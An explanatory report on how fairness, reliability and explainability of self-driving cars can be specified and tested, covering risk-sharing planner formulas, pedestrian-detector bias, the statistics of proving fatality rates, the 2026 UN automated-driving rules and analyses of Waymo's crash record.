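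The hardest cases are limits that decide whether the machine is useful at all. If a 10-centimetre margin stops a wheelchair user from getting through their bathroom door, they lose a great deal, while the likely harm from a smaller margin at low speed is a scraped hand or a damaged door frame. This is a good argument for letting them reduce the margin at walking pace or below. The argument for relaxing an exoskeleton's limits on stairs is much weaker, because a fall could be fatal and the wearer may be unable to catch themselves.

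## Can fairness, reliability and explainability be stated as precisely as a safe distance?

A wheelchair user who asks for a smaller safety margin mostly risks scraping their own hand. An automated car shifts danger between people who never agreed to it, so the public may reasonably want fairness, proof of reliability and an explanation of the car's actions. A safe following distance sets a high standard of precision for these demands, because the car can calculate it, measure the actual gap and brake if the gap is too short, and an investigator can repeat the calculation later.

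### Formulas for sharing risk

A car that gives a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic, so even an ordinary manoeuvre moves risk from one person to another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turns several ideas of how to share risk fairly into terms of a cost function. For each trajectory, the planner estimates every road user's risk R as the probability of a collision times its harm H. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on how often similar crashes in US records caused serious injury. It depends largely on the sudden change in speed, which is greater for the lighter party. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. The model deliberately leaves out age, gender and other personal traits.

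For n road users, the main terms are

- total risk: (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- equality: the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users
- protection of the worst-off: (largest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1.

The worst-off term, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on how bad the worst possible collision would be, not on how likely it is. The planner adds the risk terms, using chosen weights, to terms for travel time and comfort, and looks for the trajectory with the lowest total. It also has a maximum acceptable risk. If no trajectory stays within that limit, the planner ignores time and comfort and minimises the risk terms alone.

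The terms can conflict. Suppose a car wants to pass a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. It can keep to its lane, move over towards the oncoming car, or squeeze past at walking pace, which makes contact more likely but milder. The table gives invented risks, each calculated by multiplying the number of collisions per million such manoeuvres by the harm per collision.

| Trajectory | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total-risk term | Equality term | Largest harm |
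|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Move over | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Squeeze past slowly | 40 × 0.2 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.20 |

Minimising total risk favours keeping to the lane, equality favours moving over, and protecting the worst-off favours squeezing past. Giving the three terms equal weights does not make the decision fair, because they are on different scales. With the exponent γ at 1, harms of 0.2 to 0.75 far outweigh risks of a few millionths, and the car squeezes past. With γ at 27 it keeps to its lane, and with γ at 45 it moves over. Changing γ can therefore lead to any of the three manoeuvres, though few people would recognise setting it as an ethical choice.

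The equality term is also flawed because it measures only the differences between people's risks. It would still be zero if all three people faced a risk of 9 in a million, and it would get worse if the car moved over and cut the cyclist's risk from 3 to 2 without affecting anyone else. None of the terms account for who benefits, although the passenger saves time by passing and the cyclist gains nothing.

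Geisslinger and colleagues add a responsibility term that gives less weight to the risk of people who create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The term subtracts the sum of rᵢ × Rᵢ from the total-risk term, where rᵢ is a person's share of responsibility and Rᵢ is their risk. They say that this never gives the planner a reason to raise a responsible person's risk. As printed, however, the formula divides total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the deduction. With four road users, endangering anyone whose responsibility exceeds 0.25 would therefore improve the combined score from these two terms. Dividing the deduction by the number of road users as well would correct this. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk, so such a term might have given her risk less weight.

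Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with its terms weighted equally, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner's own car faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly less. But the harm to other road users as a whole in simulated crashes was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes to compare. The other vehicles did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

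Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to this work in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to later papers, they argue that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, combines principles that can conflict, and does not make clear how to resolve those conflicts. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) starts from a simpler principle, that everyone should face equal risk unless there is a compelling moral reason for an exception. For example, a car's occupants could fairly bear more risk than a cyclist because the car brings far more danger into traffic. This principle is easier to defend than a sum of all the terms, but applying it still requires a number for how much more risk the occupants should bear.

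### Risk as other road users see it

Geisslinger's planner calculates every risk from the car's own predictions. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, partly because they have different information. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict exactly what that driver will do, while the driver doesn't know the car is there. Their planner therefore estimates the risk twice, from its own position and from the other road user's. It can minimise the first estimate (egoistic), the second (altruistic) or their average (collective).

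They simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merging lanes and a freeway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car at much more risk without consistently helping others. It could also be slow at the T-junctions, where the car covered 46 to 51 metres on average, compared with 52 under either of the other settings. When merging, the collective planner took a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider one if they could not.

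It is encouraging that other people gain while the car loses little, but these are changes in a calculated score, not in crashes. Part of the score reflects how uncertain other people are about the car. No established model estimates this, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set three levels by hand and gave everyone in a scene the same level. Their simulated drivers also never reacted. A lower score may partly mean that other drivers would be less surprised, which is closer to perceived safety than to actual safety.

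Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, widen the question from risk to what different people want. In their example, a car follows a cyclist at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants it to stay in lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each trajectory receives a score from 0 to 1 for each person, and the total is

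S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

where the weights w add up to 1, and B is a "balance" factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the weights become less equal.

With equal weights, the best of four trajectories was the one that passed closest to the cyclist, and staying behind was the worst. The scoring formulas help explain this odd result, since a car two metres over the centre line still gets 0.67 for legality at that moment, and a car one metre closer to the cyclist than the comfort threshold still gets 0.82 for safety. Small changes in the weights abruptly changed which trajectory scored best. The balance factor cannot prevent this, because it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Suryana and colleagues also report a balance factor of 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, whereas their formula gives 0.40. They acknowledge that a police officer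 may see legality as all or nothing, and that they have no method for choosing the weights.

Surveys offer some guidance on how to weight the risks to different people. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a study in which 1,807 people in Germany each positioned a self-driving car between two other road users on a screen. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They moved it about as far when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. They gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one occupant. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight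 countries.

These choices fit the total-risk principle better than the equality principle, because they put a smaller group at somewhat more risk to protect a larger one. But the participants saw still pictures and knew the outcome of every collision. A vehicle's sensors also may not detect how many people are in the next car.

### People whom the car does not detect

The total-risk formula adds up the risks of all *detected* road users, so someone whom the sensors miss counts for nothing in it. A planner can share out risk perfectly by its own reckoning and still be unfair if it detects some people less often than others. Researchers measure this with the equal opportunity difference:

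EOD = miss rate for one group − miss rate for the other

A detector's miss rate is the share of people present that it fails to find. If it misses 12% of children and 8% of adults, the difference is 4 percentage points.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the proportion of children missed exceeded that of adults by 20.14%. The overall gaps by gender (1.19%) and skin tone (0.44%) were small, but at night the detectors missed women more often than men. Only the images from the United States had enough people with dark skin for the skin-tone comparison. Two annotators judged age and gender by eye.

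Posture also affects how well detectors find pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to do worse on people with their legs together, with straight elbows or seen from the side. The side view is the most worrying, because it usually means someone is crossing the car's path. Detection also suffered more when the lower body was hidden than when the head was. For the best detector at a low confidence threshold, a hidden knee raised the miss rate by nearly 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a hidden eye.

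The equal opportunity difference doesn't measure false alarms, which can't be assigned to a group because no person is present. It also has the same flaw as the equality term, since a detector that misses 40% of people in every group gets the best possible score, zero. A useful standard therefore has to cap each group's miss rate as well as the difference between groups. Designers could narrow a gap by making the vehicle react to fainter signs of a child, but it would then brake needlessly more often. In the European images, the best detector missed 1.2% of people when it kept every detection and 10.8% when it kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.75.

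Greater fairness need not reduce accuracy, though. That detector, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest bias, and Li and colleagues found that brighter scenes could improve both fairness and detection.

All these tests used research software on single camera images. A car that combines cameras with radar and lidar over several seconds may miss far fewer people, and the gaps in detection between groups may differ. Tests of cars on sale are less detailed but also show the problem. According to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), the motoring association AAA found that recent pedestrian braking systems failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothing meant to protect road workers and pedestrians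 may hide them from some systems. IIHS, which US insurers fund, has also found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, so they can help people on average while protecting some groups poorly.

Even when automatic braking protects a pedestrian, it can shift some risk to the car's occupants. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) notes that abrupt automatic stops throw occupants about. Children often sit in odd postures, and a seat belt may protect them less well if a crash follows. The hospital's researchers do not claim that this movement is dangerous in itself, but a fairness formula that covers only people outside the car would leave it out.

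### How many miles prove a failure rate?

Reliability has a much older and simpler definition than fairness. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

A car with a rate of 1 failure per 10,000 miles has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 miles without a failure.

The harder task is to work back from a clean record to the rate. The usual approach asks how high the rate could be before a clean record became implausible. Setting the probability above to 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper bound:

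λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Human drivers in the United States have been involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence therefore takes 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) miles without a death, which is the 275 million mentioned earlier. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need five and a half years. The 95% means that cars as dangerous as human drivers would drive that far without a death only one time in twenty, not that the tested cars have a 95% probability of being safer.

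A single death does not rule out success, but it raises the bar.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 578 million |

A car whose true fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers will still be involved in some deaths, and it would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing statistically that it is safer. Companies therefore also count less severe events, such as injuries or airbag deployments, which are common enough to measure sooner. These counts indicate the fatality rate only if the car has the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers. That ratio would differ for a car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian.

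Aviation sets a stricter target and proves it differently. Authorities require any system failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", interpreted as about one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single failure can cause such an outcome. Testing alone could never demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate, because it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the design. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft needs only one of them, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. As with a car's two sensing systems, the result depends on the failures being independent.

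The gap between the figures for cars and aircraft is smaller than it looks. At an average of 30 miles an hour, there is one death per 3 million hours of human driving. The aviation target applies to each type of failure separately. It was set on the assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred such types, so the total is one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours. However, one catastrophe can kill hundreds of people.

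Neither method suits software well. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design errors that recur whenever the same conditions do. Aviation standards therefore specify how thoroughly developers must define, review and test software, rather than assigning it a failure rate. The requirements are strictest where an error could be catastrophic. Meeting them provides evidence of care, but not a number that can be compared with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

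Software updates complicate the count further. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then covers 12 million miles, and even if no one dies, the upper bound is 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. Restarting the count after every update would make proof impossible, but carrying over all the old miles means assuming that the update made nothing worse. A reasonable compromise is to carry over miles only for the parts of driving that a change demonstrably could not affect, and to test the rest again. Carrying miles over from one place to another requires the same care, because a million miles in dry Arizona are little evidence of safety in snow. These problems affect even the crash records of today's largest driverless fleets.

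### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation can be a record of what the software did, a statement of what would have changed its decision, or an account constructed afterwards for software that is hard to interpret. These differ greatly in how well anyone can check them.

A rulebook makes it easy to record which rule decided an action. In the earlier example, where the automated car waited behind a person unloading a parked car, the trace would show that waiting broke only the rule on progress, while the alternatives broke higher-ranked rules on clearance and the centre line. An investigator can confirm this by running the same inputs through the same software. But a trace can't explain steps it doesn't record. The log from Tempe showed that the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which was enough to find the flaw in how it predicted her path, but it could not show why the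 neural network took her for a vehicle.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have led to a different decision:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the actual situation and x′ an imagined one. In the parked-car case, one answer is that the car would have driven past if there had been 60 centimetres more room. Another is that it would have crossed the line if progress had ranked above lane keeping. Both are true, but the extra room is more useful to a passenger and the ranking to a regulator. Finding the smallest change also requires a common scale for metres, seconds and ranks, so the explanation depends on weights just as the decision does. For a neural network, the smallest change may be a faint pattern of altered pixels that no person would notice. It would be correct and almost useless.

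Suryana and colleagues suggest a related check, in which regulators work out which weights given to the driver, the cyclist and the law would have produced the trajectory a car took. This needs no access to the company's code. However, many different sets of weights may produce the same trajectory, and a set that does so need not be the reason the car took it.

Post-hoc methods try to explain the decisions of networks that have no readable rules. One common method varies the input slightly many times, then fits a simple formula to the network's responses. Another colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. A third has a language model describe the decision in words. All three can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the network works.

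### Testing whether an explanation is true

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the software reached its decision. If the explanation is a simple formula fitted to the network's behaviour, they measure how often the two agree on similar inputs. A formula that agrees in 95% of cases may still disagree when there is a hazard. If the explanation is an image coloured to show which areas were important, they can blank out those areas and check whether the decision changes more than when they blank out random ones. However, the grey patches may themselves change the decision, because a street scene with patches is unlike anything in the network's training data.

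In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that produce pictures meant to explain the decisions of image networks. They replaced the networks' trained values with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same pictures, which traced the outlines of objects in the image and explained nothing about the network.

People do not reliably spot such failures. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people predicted apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at guessing what it would predict, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in.

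Explanations can still help a driver. In a 2015 simulator study by Jeamin Koo and colleagues, 64 people drove a car that sometimes braked by itself. Messages about why it was braking led to better driving than messages that only described what it was doing. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. Na Du and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted an automated car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it did so afterwards. Neither study shows that people trusted the car only when it deserved trust, so higher trust is a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

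Current rules and guidance reflect these limits. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a recorder that stores when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre, but not why. The European aviation regulator, EASA, goes further in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for pilots and controllers, who need explanations they can use immediately during the flight. The guidance is not legally binding, and it leaves developers to show that an explanation suits its purpose.

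### What a designer can enforce

Of the fairness criteria, a limit on each person's estimated risk comes closest to the precision of a safe distance. The planner can check every trajectory against the limit, which, unlike equality, can't be satisfied by making others worse off. The limit can be a hard constraint as long as some trajectory meets it, and the planner can then choose the one with the lowest total risk among those that do. Equality and responsibility are better treated as small weights or left to a later review, because enforcing either strictly can justify harming someone for no benefit.

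A limit on unequal detection can be a condition for releasing the software, but it can't be enforced while the car is driving because the software has no record of the people it misses. By the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of children takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. That many are needed for each combination of age, posture, clothing and lighting that a regulator wants to cover. Ten postures, five kinds of clothing and four light levels make 200 combinations, which require about 60,000 encounters.

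A fatality rate always serves as evidence, because it summarises a long record and cannot be used to choose a planner's next action. Engineers can turn it into limits on individual parts, as they do in aviation. For explanations, a regulator can require the car to keep a complete log from which the decision can be reproduced by replay. This requires storage and may rule out some efficient designs, such as those using a network whose output varies slightly from run to run. Engineers can use a post-hoc explanation to help decide where to look for a fault, but it should not count as proof that there is none.

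Improving one property can also invalidate the evidence for another. Suppose a company's cars have driven 275 million miles without a death, and the company then discovers that they fail to detect children more often than adults. Correcting the fault means releasing software with no record, but keeping the proven version leaves children less protected for years. A targeted test is more useful here than the clean record, because a few hundred staged encounters with child-sized dummies can show whether the correction works. The old miles are still useful evidence for everything the correction did not change.

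## What does the law demand of driverless cars, and what does their record show?

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, voted for the first worldwide rules on self-driving cars. A new car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove a low fatality rate. Approval authorities cannot wait that long, so the rules require other evidence.

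### The UN rules of June 2026

WP.29 approved two parallel texts. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle and other members accept that approval. GTR 26, a global technical regulation, is for countries that bring such rules into their own law, including the United States and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

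UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe the main duties. A manufacturer must

- run an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life
- test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- present a safety case
- fit a data recorder, and monitor and report how the cars perform after sale.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians when driving at 50 km/h at night, and support this with measurements showing that the sensors detect people at 60 metres and the car stops within 30 metres. It would also need to explain what happens in rain or when a sensor fails. An assessor can then challenge each step separately, which is harder to do with a single crash rate.

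Regulation 185 is not yet law. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections, although UN News had reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object by the end of January 2027. It would then take effect at once, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet.

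### Which human driver is the standard?

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the rules' central principle requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The principle gives no crash rate or reaction time for such a driver.

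Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they interpret it and have to allow for national differences. They may simulate a reference driver, define good behaviour directly or combine several methods. The guidance does not presume that any of these approaches is better.

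Whether a driverless car meets a safety standard can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose average drivers crash four times per million miles, and sober, attentive drivers crash twice. A car that crashes three times per million miles is safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one.

An older UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, includes two formulas for how a good driver reacts, and they show how hard it is to be more exact. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both and found that one did not seem to behave like a competent and careful driver, while the other seemed overly careful. According to *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles*, which proposes a model for merging onto a motorway, existing models of this kind apply only when one car follows another.

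The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) bases its method on behaviour instead. It turns what society expects of drivers into mathematical conditions, ranks them by importance, and sets the range of values that competent drivers keep to. The result resembles a rulebook, but an assessor uses it to judge a car from outside.

Leaving the method open avoids writing a poor formula into law. But it lets two manufacturers compare their cars with different benchmark drivers, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on whether approval authorities challenge their choices.

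### A limit on caution

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, so a car that waits indefinitely at a junction can break the rules even if it hits no one.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises guidance on this paragraph that the UK proposed in April 2026. The guidance would still let the car interact normally with traffic, even when other drivers have to adjust their speed, such as when it joins from a slip road, slows for traffic lights or waits to turn across oncoming traffic. Without this clarification, a manufacturer might read the paragraph as a ban on making anyone else slow down, which would make merging into a busy road almost impossible.

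The guidance does not specify how many seconds of delay are unreasonable, or how much risk a car may take to avoid causing them. Suppose a hesitating car holds up 20 drivers for 30 seconds each, or ten minutes in total. A planner that used the official US value of time for everyone would allow an added fatality risk of about 260 in a billion to avoid that delay, 60 times as much as it would allow to save one passenger 10 seconds. The principle of the careful driver does not support this calculation, because a careful driver eventually goes but does not take bigger risks when the queue behind is longer.

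A separate UK proposal would require the car to have a way to detect and respond to instructions from police and other officials who direct traffic, such as "pull over" or "move out of the way". The manufacturer could meet this duty partly through remote staff, or by letting an officer drive the car.

By November 2026, the working party behind the rules had submitted a full guidance document to WP.29, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026). It was also planning a second phase of work. Japan has asked for a review of cars in which a single AI model does everything from sensing to steering, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the model's decisions or trace the cause of an accident.

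### The EU, Britain and the United States

The table compares the position in late 2026.

| | Who decides before the car drives itself | Safety comparator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | national approval authority | competent and careful driver | objection period still open |
| European Union | approval authority, with national rules on road use | manually driven vehicle | in force since 2022, later amended |
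| Great Britain | government authorisation | careful and competent drivers | Act passed in 2024, not yet fully in force |
| United States | manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and states regulate its use | none in federal law | federal performance standards in development |

The EU already has its own approval rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally covered three uses: transport within a set area, transport along a set route between hubs, and automated valet parking. The Commission has since amended it, and the current version dates from March 2026.

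The 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The definition doesn't require the human driver to be careful, so the car with three crashes per million miles could pass. It also combines everyone's risk, so a car could pass while making cyclists less safe if its passengers' safety improved by more. The text explicitly includes dangers from false and missed detections.

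Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for authorised cars. The principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also requires the cars to drive "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. These definitions allow some risk but leave the acceptable amount to later decisions. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

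In the United States, no federal authority approves an automated driving system before it goes into use. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the states decide whether the cars may operate without a driver. An opinion article on Streetsblog reports that in July 2026 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, said it was accelerating work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. At the end of that month the agency also asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, including on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency responders. The comment period runs until July 2027. American officials welcomed the draft global regulation and said they would publish it for comment, but it has no effect on US manufacturers until NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

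For now, US regulators learn about driverless cars mainly through crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the distance they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### Waymo's crash record

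The robotaxi company Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists 86% less frequent.

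The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo charts its 95% confidence intervals. A rough calculation from these counts, treating the expected number as exact, gives a range of 85% to 99% for the true reduction. For crashes with any injury, the range is about 79% to 85%. These ranges account for chance but not for a poorly chosen benchmark. Waymo also leaves a serious crash out of the count if it cannot obtain the police report in time, which could matter when the total is about three.

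*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that has not yet been published in a journal, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

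| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50.0 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | −82% | −81% |

The two comparisons give almost the same percentage from very different rates. Waymo counts every alleged injury to anyone in the crash. It also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers did not adjust the human figures, and instead removed Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported.

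### How far the benchmark matters

Without that filter, Waymo would have looked 80% worse than human drivers instead of 68% better. Its driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in the federal data, or about 7.4 per million miles, compared with the rate of crashes that human drivers reported to the police. Most of the 372 were tiny contacts, so removing them makes sense, but doing so is a matter of judgement.

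Teoh and colleagues read each company's description of the crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in all the companies' crashes. These appeared in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the classes reflect real differences between the crashes.

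The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two Waymo crashes. If the human rate is treated as exact, the San Francisco reduction could be from about 4% to 58%, given chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weaker result in San Francisco. The human figures support this, since about 53% of reported human crashes in the San Francisco area caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. It is more likely that police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes than that drivers there have fewer. Such under-recording would make human drivers look safer than they are. For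 injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers', though this is based on only five crashes.

For the same city, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's method concentrates on the streets its cars use. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the adjusted IIHS benchmark would give a reduction of about 64% instead of 90%. This comparison mixes two methods and two periods, so 64% isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the comparison area can affect the result.

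The mix of cities has little effect on the overall result. If human drivers had divided their miles among the four cities in the same proportions as Waymo, the 68% would become 67%.

Road type is harder to adjust for. Both comparisons leave out freeways, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Without the miles driven at each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the difference road type explains.

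Empty cars also lower the injury rate. The Waymo car had no one inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with somebody on board. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence of how well the car drives.

All this evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities. It doesn't apply to other companies or show whether the cars match a competent and careful driver. Teoh and colleagues stress that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

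### A simulated careful driver

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), a computer model of a careful driver that can be put into the same situation as an automated car. Waymo developed the model with researchers at Delft University of Technology and described it in *Nature Communications*.

ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to minimise surprise. The model repeats a cycle. It

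1. predicts what other road users will do
2. compares its predictions with what happens, and builds up "surprise" when they differ
3. updates its beliefs about what the others intend
4. chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both.

Suppose a car on a side road should give way but keeps rolling forward. The model first predicts that the car will stop. As the car comes closer without slowing, the model's measure of surprise builds up until the model revises its prediction and brakes. This gradual build-up of evidence produces a human-like delay without a fixed reaction time.

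Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict, and it mainly estimates when that driver would react. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), Waymo researchers used NIEON in simulations based on real fatal collisions. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the crash comparisons use, because it is never drunk or distracted. But 16 conflicts is a small sample, and Waymo built the software, the model and the simulation.

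A model of a human driver that only reacts to hazards can also leave out the most important part of careful driving, which is slowing down before a hazard appears. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an inquiry. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and that its car braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before contact. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. This comparison assumes that the human would have been driving at the same speed as the Waymo car when the child ran out. A careful driver who saw parked cars and children outside a school might already have been going more slowly, and could perhaps have stopped.

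ReD can represent such anticipation because it models how drivers avoid getting into conflicts. Waymo also says that ReD needs no hand-written rules and could be run on thousands of scenarios. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can test whether the model drives as competent people do. Until they have, regulators should treat ReD as Waymo's proposal for how they should judge its cars.

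### What crash rates leave out

A driverless car that blocks the entrance to a fire station may cause great harm without hitting anything, and crash statistics would not record it. The San Francisco fire department logged more than 50 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work in 2023. According to Streetsblog, NHTSA warned in July 2026 that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

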